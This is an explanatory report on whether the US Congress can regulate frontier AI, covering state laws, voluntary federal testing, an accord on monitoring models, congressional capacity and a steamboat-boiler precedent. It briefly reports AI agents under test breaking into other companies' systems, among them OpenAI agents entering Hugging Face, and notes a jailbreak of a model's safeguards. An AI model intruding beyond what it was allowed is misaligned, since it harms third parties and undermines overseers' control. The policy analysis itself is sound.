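# Can the US Congress write effective rules for AI, and what would government inspection of AI systems need?

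## What would it mean to regulate and inspect AI, and what does US law require now?

American lawmakers are debating how to govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Part of the debate is about whether Congress can write sound rules for them, since many observers think it is too slow, too divided or too poorly informed. The rest is about inspection. Some proposals would have federal officials inspect AI developers much as they inspect nuclear plants, aircraft makers and banks, although nobody, including the engineers who train the models, fully understands how the models work.

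As of December 2026, no federal statute governs the safety of frontier models. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, and the federal government works mostly through voluntary arrangements with companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier safety laws.

### How developers make a frontier model

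A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, converted to numbers, and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers the function uses in its calculations. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers give the model a passage, compare its prediction with the fragment that came next, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this for trillions of fragments.

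Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers often use it to decide which models a rule should cover. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A machine performing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of specialized chips. Compute is a convenient threshold because a company can count it before anyone has tested the model, but it is crude, since it only loosely tracks what the model can do.

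The first round of training produces a system that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of carefully chosen material: example answers, human ratings, or tasks such as programming problems where a computer can check the result and reward success. Fine-tuning turns the system into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. It can also make the model usable as an agent, which carries out a long task by operating other software. Before public release, and sometimes instead of it, the company's own staff use the model for research and coding. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover this internal deployment.

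A developer can print every weight in a finished model but can't work out how the model behaves simply by reading them. An engineer chose each dimension on a bridge's blueprint for a reason, whereas nobody chose the value of any weight, because training kept whatever reduced the error. A fact or habit that the model has picked up is usually spread over many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts and habits. The developer therefore knows what it rewarded but not what mechanism the model acquired as a result. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, have traced only some of these mechanisms. For the rest, developers find out what a model does by running it, and a test result is firm evidence only about the inputs they tried.

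### Kinds of rule and kinds of check

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, such as California's SB 53. Legislatures often leave technical detail to an agency, whose own binding rules are called regulations. New York's new AI law, for example, creates an office and gives it authority to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A licensing regime requires a company to get the government's approval before it acts, whereas an ordinary statute lets it act without approval as long as it follows the rules. A utility, for instance, may not run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No American law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, like the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Breaking it may hurt a company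 politically but carries no fine.

People also confuse the terms for checking AI, sometimes even when drafting bills. An evaluation tests the model. For example, an examiner might have the model try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs evaluations of this sort. An audit checks whether a company's conduct and records meet a stated standard. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. A model could do well in every evaluation while its developer neglected promised security measures, which only an audit would detect.

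An inspection differs from both because officials, or people they license, have a legal right of access, and the company cannot turn them away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power reactors on this basis. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet. The state laws rely on documents that developers publish, incident reports and, in Illinois, private auditors hired by the developer.

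### What the state laws require

California acted first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models above the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, which is its plan for finding and limiting severe risks, and must then "implement" and "comply with" it, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). All covered developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state's emergency services office of a critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

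SB 53 works mainly by requiring developers to follow the rules they set for themselves. The company, not the statute, decides how much risk is too much and which tests a model must pass. This spares legislators from writing technical standards that might be out of date within a year, but it also lets a developer limit its obligations by promising little.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be more like California's law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports,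 and must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The negotiations removed third-party audits, whistleblower protections and the original level of fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). When the governor announced the deal, her office said the new maximum fines would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

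New York went further than California in one respect. It is setting up a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the office, which will administer the act and enforce parts of it alongside the attorney general. The office can also accept a federal law or federal guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, so that developers don't have to report the same incident twice if the federal government ever sets a standard.

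Illinois restored the audit requirement in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law's central provision requires a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. The California and New York laws have no similar requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from disclosure to verification. That description is fair, since an auditor can ask for records, while a disclosure law leaves the public relying on the developer's word. But the audit only tests compliance, and the company itself writes much of the framework it must comply with.

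The other Illinois duties resemble those in the older laws. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models, which partly addresses the problem of models being used inside the company before release. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it is negligible, so any deterrence probably comes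 more from publicity and lawsuits than from the fine.

The Illinois act takes effect in stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosures to the state and whistleblower protection start on January 1, 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028. The law firm argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because no developer is likely to build one compliance programme for Illinois and another for Ohio.

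Two more California laws, both signed on September 9, 2026, address who qualifies as an auditor and add no duties for developers. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private assessors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account failings such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

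Section 8898.4 expressly rules out any requirement that developers hire an IVO, and the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described the scheme as voluntary and flexible. Developers do have a mild incentive to hire one, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer was audited to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

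AB 1405 has more force, though again only over auditors. The agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits. A registered auditor may not audit a company if it has a stake in that company that would reasonably impair its independence, and may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general. The law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with an audited company only while they are working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

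The state deadlines align poorly. Illinois' audit requirement takes effect on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, and a year before California bars unregistered auditors from the work. There is also no settled view of what an audit should measure. At a Washington panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that lawmakers need to define this first (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

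Congress could displace the state laws by passing a federal statute, which lawyers call preemption. The Trump administration has tried to displace them without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main attempts of the past year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None was an act of Congress, and the frontier laws of all three states remain on the books.

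### What the federal government asks for

CAISI is the oldest part of the voluntary federal layer. It sits in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it mainly tests models before release, by agreement with their developers, for national security risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Developers can decline, and CAISI has no power to compel access or delay a release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and that the head of the parent institute took over temporarily.

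President Trump added a second arrangement on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, several agencies build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from this restricted release, though press accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in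 biology would not meet it.

A company that declines faces no formal consequence. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. Outsiders have found it hard to judge the rest of the scheme because the White House sent draft standards to the developers in July without publishing them. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to release the framework.

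The government has restricted an AI company's models at least once after the company refused a request. About two weeks after the order, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly alerted them to a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow flaw did not justify pulling the models. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on both models. Such controls restrict who may use a technology abroad and which foreign nationals may use it in the United States. Anthropic could not identify the restricted users in real time, so it shut off public access worldwide. The department let about 100 vetted American companies and several public bodies resume using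 Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30.

The episode shows that the executive branch can take a frontier model off the market in days, using powers that Congress granted for other purposes. It does not show that review under the June order is in effect compulsory, because Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw models, not a request for review. Whether the executive branch used its powers lawfully is a separate question. Four House members from both parties wrote to demand the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. Later that month, at the White House's request, OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organizations, which it had not planned to do.

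The president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29. (An order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed.) The accord followed a summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Each company commits to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the results. The accord establishes no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own.

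Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It does not bind developers that never signed, and it sets no penalty for signatories that stop complying. The signatories allowed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

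At the federal level, that would almost certainly need Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. He had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. None of the three speakers at the December panel would predict a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers came closest, expecting some movement but doubting that the result would be comprehensive.

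## Why do people doubt that Congress can write sound rules for AI?

Doubts about Congress rest on five claims. Members lack technical knowledge. The companies they would regulate supply the expertise and much of the campaign money. Committees, the filibuster and divided government block even measures that most members support. AI changes faster than law. A rule written this early will target the wrong thing. These claims need to be considered separately because a remedy for one may not address another. Hiring more experts, for instance, would not change the number of votes a bill needs in the Senate.

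### Technical knowledge

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN in September 2026 that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He concluded that any regulation would have to be a partnership with AI companies.

Most members of Congress know less about AI than the engineers who build it. But the same is true of medicines and aircraft, which Congress regulates anyway, so this is a reason for doubt only if Congress also lacks its own experts to consult. For about two decades, it had an office that provided such expertise.

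In the 1960s members complained that they depended on the executive branch for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* sets out its history. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set the office's policy. Committee chairs could ask for a study. Staff and outside contractors then gathered evidence, consulted experts and wrote a report that described the options and their likely effects without recommending one. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. In its last full year it had a budget of $21.3 million and a cap of 143 employees,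 plus contractors.

OTA was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said many came well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, particularly after it cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to shrink government, ended OTA's funding. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the cut in the House, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. The Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic". Congress never repealed the law that created the office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money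 out.

Two other agencies now do parts of OTA's job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then opened a science and technology team with 49 analysts and announced plans to expand it to 140, roughly the size of OTA's old staff, though the team covers every technology and not only AI. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports. In fiscal 2019 it had a budget of $125 million and 543 employees, while GAO had $589 million and 3,250, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Those totals cover all of the two agencies' work, from farm subsidies to weapons contracts.

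Since 1995, Congress has had technical advice but no body whose main job is to study technologies in depth for its committees. Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment in its old form would not suit AI well, because a developer would have replaced a frontier model by the time an 18-month study of it was finished. A smaller team that could brief a committee within weeks would probably help more.

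Some members of Congress already have technical training. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, studied at Caltech, earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence at UCLA and founded a video game company. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a computer science degree, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worked for years as a particle physicist. Obernolte and Lieu led a House task force with 12 members from each party. The task force had clearly studied the subject, and its December 2024 report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The report advised Congress to proceed step by step and to rely on the agencies that already supervise particular industries.

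In November 2026 three House members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with 26 colleagues, seven of them Republicans, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). The caucus plans to have developers, outside experts and officials brief members after serious incidents, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). It also wants to give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. A caucus is an informal group and can't send a bill to the floor. A few dozen informed members are enough to draft a competent law but too few to pass one. They also still learn most of what they know about the inside of AI companies from the companies themselves.

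### Company expertise and campaign money

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI did not know for roughly a week. Ten House members from both parties cited the delay in a September letter to House leaders, and wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. No federal law requires a developer to report such an incident, so a member of Congress who wants to know how often they happen has to ask the companies and has little means of checking the answer.

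The companies also influence which proposals look moderate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. Liccardo thought that part of the debate could move quickly. A sceptic could take the same agreement as a sign that the companies have confined the debate to rules they find acceptable. Liccardo and the sceptic could both be right, since a rule that a company prefers can still be useful.

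Political spending by the AI industry is another reason for doubt. Two networks of political groups, both funded by people or companies in the industry, spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants a single, light national standard. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stricter oversight. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

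| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41 (two races uncalled at the time) | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its advertising also avoided AI. The group planned to talk about the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The crypto industry had used the same approach in 2024. A voter could not tell from such an advertisement what the donors wanted from the candidate.

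The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic House primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's frontier AI law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, Public First spent $15 million to support him, and he lost. Because the side that spent more lost, the race is weak evidence that money alone decides such contests, but other state legislators considering an AI law will have noticed it.

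Several facts count against the idea that the AI industry has bought Congress. Companies in the industry disagree with each other. Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Recipients also don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his June primary, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported, and in July he introduced the strictest federal AI bill with serious support from both parties. The group also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Donors also have to contend with public opinion. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society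 more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear those voters more than pro-AI spending.

Those points weaken the claim but don't refute it. Because Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future are rivals, Congress has two industry positions to choose from, but no donor of comparable size would support a measure that both disliked. Political donations can also affect legislation without deciding an election. A bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, so a donor with access to a few well-placed members can stop or weaken it far more easily than another donor can get one passed.

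### Committees, the filibuster and divided government

Congress has done little on AI since 2025. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had passed a ten-year ban, and the Senate's version tied a similar ban to federal broadband money. The vote showed that almost no senator wanted to defend the moratorium in that form, but it wasn't evidence that senators agreed on a federal rule to supplement or replace state laws, and no such rule followed.

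The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president signed in May 2025, is the main exception. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. The House passed it 409 to 2, and no senator objected. The act shows that Congress can legislate quickly on AI when the harm is already visible and the duty is easy to state, but the dangers of frontier models meet neither condition.

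Privacy law is a less encouraging comparison. Congress has debated a general privacy law for years but never passed one. In 2022 a House committee approved a bill 53 to 2, but it died without a floor vote, partly because California leaders objected that it would override their state's stronger law. Overriding state law, known as preemption, is also the part of the 2026 AI proposals that draws the most opposition.

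The committee system can also stall an AI bill, largely regardless of what members think of AI. Each House committee has jurisdiction over certain subjects, and a bill that touches several subjects can go to several committees, any of which may decline to act on it. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and workforce training as well as frontier safety, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees. They split it into smaller bills. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, Saxena reports, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, and even this narrower bill went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).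 Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

A select committee, a special panel that a chamber sets up for one subject, could in principle bring this scattered work together. Lieu pitched one to Democratic leaders before the election, and in October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled it out. After Democrats won, some of their incoming committee leaders began lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership race on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. A larger Democratic majority would not settle the dispute, because it is among Democrats, whose party says it wants to regulate AI.

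Getting enough votes would be no easier. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise use the filibuster to delay a final vote indefinitely. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Johnson, who remains Speaker until January, let the House leave for a six-week recess that month without a vote on AI.

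Big bipartisan laws still pass, usually after a crisis. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. It approved $1.2 trillion for infrastructure, $280 billion for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. These examples show that major bills can pass despite the 60-vote rule. They are weaker evidence of what can pass under divided government, because Democrats then held the House, the Senate and the presidency. A better precedent is the April 2024 law that ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, which passed in a package with foreign aid while each party controlled one chamber.

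AI measures could pass the same way. In November 2026 both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. A package like that suits short provisions that leaders already agree on, but it would be harder to use for a new licensing scheme with disputed effects on state law. Of the five claims, this one has the most evidence, and it doesn't depend on how much members of Congress know about AI.

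### The pace of change

Critics claim that AI moves faster than law, and the FRONTIER Act's deadlines show how long the legal process could take. The bill would require each "very large" developer to retain a licensed assessor (an IVO) to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027. The Commerce Department would have 180 days, until the end of June 2027, to write the licensing rules, according to the summary in PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*. If the department then issued the first licence at once, a developer would have up to a year, until mid-2028, to retain an assessor. The assessor's first report could come up to six months later, in December 2028, about 24 months after the bill became law.

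METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much a model might change in that time. It estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period since 2019, which makes 3.4 doublings in 24 months, or growth of about 11-fold. More recent estimates, including Anthropic's in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), are nearer four months, which makes six doublings, or 64-fold. If a model could manage a 16-hour task when the president signed the bill, its successor at the time of the first report could manage a task of about 180 hours (about a month of full-time work) on the slower trend, or a little over 1,000 hours (about half a year) on the faster one.

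The calculation's assumptions don't all err in the same direction. A developer might retain an assessor well before the deadline, but the department might miss its own. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that every duty to write regulations or set up reporting channels falls due in the same 180 days. The office would also have to license assessors and review developers' reports. The starting date is optimistic too, because the bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

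The growth figures are less reliable than the legal ones. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%. In May, it said that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level that at least one model had already reached. The 64-fold figure therefore extends a trend beyond the range in which anyone can check it. Task length also does not measure danger. A model that works unaided for 64 times as long gives a supervisor fewer natural points to step in, but it is not 64 times as likely to cause a disaster.

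Even if the lower figure is right, a statute that listed particular tests would fail. The FRONTIER Act's defenders reply that it lists none. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the bill stays flexible because it licenses assessors "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, a group that has long promoted this model, also argues that it is flexible, because competing assessors can improve their methods and the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves poor. Fathom is defending its own idea, but the distinction between listing tests and licensing assessors is sound, because a duty to submit to a competent assessment still applies when the tests change.

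The reply works less well for the period before the assessments begin. For up to a year after the first licence, assessors could use the latest methods but no developer might be obliged to hire them. Other duties in the bill would start sooner, including a confidential channel for incident reports within 180 days. Half of the delay is the year that developers get to retain an assessor, and Congress could shorten that without knowing anything more about AI. It could not remove the gap between one assessment and the next. The bill requires an assessment at least every six months, and on the four-month doubling trend, the length of tasks a model can complete would nearly triple in that time.

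### Rules that miss their target

The last claim would apply even to a well-informed Congress that acted fast. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave its classic statement in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that society faces a dilemma in controlling a new technology. Early on, control is easy because few people depend on the technology and its makers can still change it, but nobody knows what to control because the harmful effects have not appeared yet. Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016) quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is expensive.

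His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. That was a reasonable view at the time, because dust was already affecting people, while traffic deaths, suburbs and air pollution on a modern scale came only when millions of people drove. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why this is the usual pattern. Early on, a technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as companies turn it into products, spread it widely and build it into social and economic life.

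Lawmakers could easily focus on the wrong thing when they write rules for AI. Executive Order 14409 singles out models by their hacking ability alone, and the events of last summer are likely to push Congress further towards that one danger. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* carries a similar risk because its threshold counts only the computing that a developer uses for the original training and later fine-tuning. That count misses the gains developers can get by letting a finished model work for longer on each problem. The Commerce Department could adjust the bill's thresholds, but PRIA's summary mentions only a power to raise them. If that is its only power, the department could release companies from the law but could not bring in a smaller developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

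The other half of the dilemma is a reason not to wait. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its products regularly, and the industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips. Each year of delay adds users, investors and employees who would lose something if the rules changed, and some of them will fund campaigns. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Collingridge's argument gives a reason to think Peters is right, although politicians often say such things about their own bills.

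Collingridge advised decision-makers who cannot foresee a technology's effects to prefer choices they can easily reverse and to look actively for signs of error, so he did not consider early control hopeless. This approach is a form of incrementalism, which Genus and Stirling discuss in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, their review of his work for current debates about responsible innovation. His advice suggests judging an AI bill by what happens if its drafters have guessed wrong.

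On that test, rules that produce information do well. Congress can require companies to report serious incidents without knowing in advance which kind will matter most, and it can use the reports to decide what its next law should cover. An emergency power to suspend a model does reasonably well if it expires unless officials renew it, as the FRONTIER Act's would after at most 90 days. A broad ban on state laws does badly because it stops states from correcting a federal mistake. Trahan's reworked version would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so if Congress underestimated the danger, a state could pass a stricter law without waiting for 60 senators to agree.

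## Has Congress regulated a dangerous technology well before it was understood?

Congress regulated steamboat boilers effectively before they were understood, although its first law failed and it passed a better one only 14 years later. It did much worse with industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left regulators almost unable to act, even against asbestos, whose dangers doctors understood well. Congress's early laws on nuclear power and medicines had mixed results.

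### Steamboat boilers

From the 1820s, steamboats carried much of the trade and travel of the American interior, and their boilers kept exploding. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Most explosions happened on the Mississippi and the other western rivers, where 185 boats blew up over three decades, compared with 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

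Experts disagreed about why steamboat boilers exploded. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that fresh water pumped into hot, dry steam flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. Boatmen knew that explosions tended to follow low water but could not explain why. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council failed to settle the cause but still recommended safety rules.

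Congress took longer to act. In 1824 the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but a House bill on such explosions died. After the Helen McGregor killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, the House told the Treasury secretary to investigate. He paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to run experiments, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. This gave Congress independent expertise without requiring its members to understand steam themselves. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache tested boilers, and blew some up in a quarry. The team showed that water did not decompose inside a boiler, and that adding water to hot, dry steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it. It also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, so a weak boiler was dangerous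 even in ordinary use.

Congress then made poor use of the results. In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and in July Congress passed its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months and their hulls every year. When an owner applied, the local federal judge appointed an inspector, who could have no stake in making boilers or engines. The owner paid him $5 per inspection. The inspector certified whether "in his or their opinion" the boiler was sound, but the act prescribed no test and no maximum pressure.

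These fees were an inspector's only income from the work, and Langlois and colleagues write that inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could not tell by looking at a boiler how much pressure its iron would bear. The act also relied on the courts. It made negligent crew members liable for manslaughter and treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could prove otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

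The defects were soon obvious. According to a congressional document from about 1840, the law "falls far short" of protecting the public, and about 200 people had died in the past year. Members of Congress proposed fixes, including an 1844 bill to set qualifications for engineers. Few people on the rivers had read the Franklin Institute's report, which had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the commissioner of patents reprinted long extracts in his own report and had 10,000 copies made.

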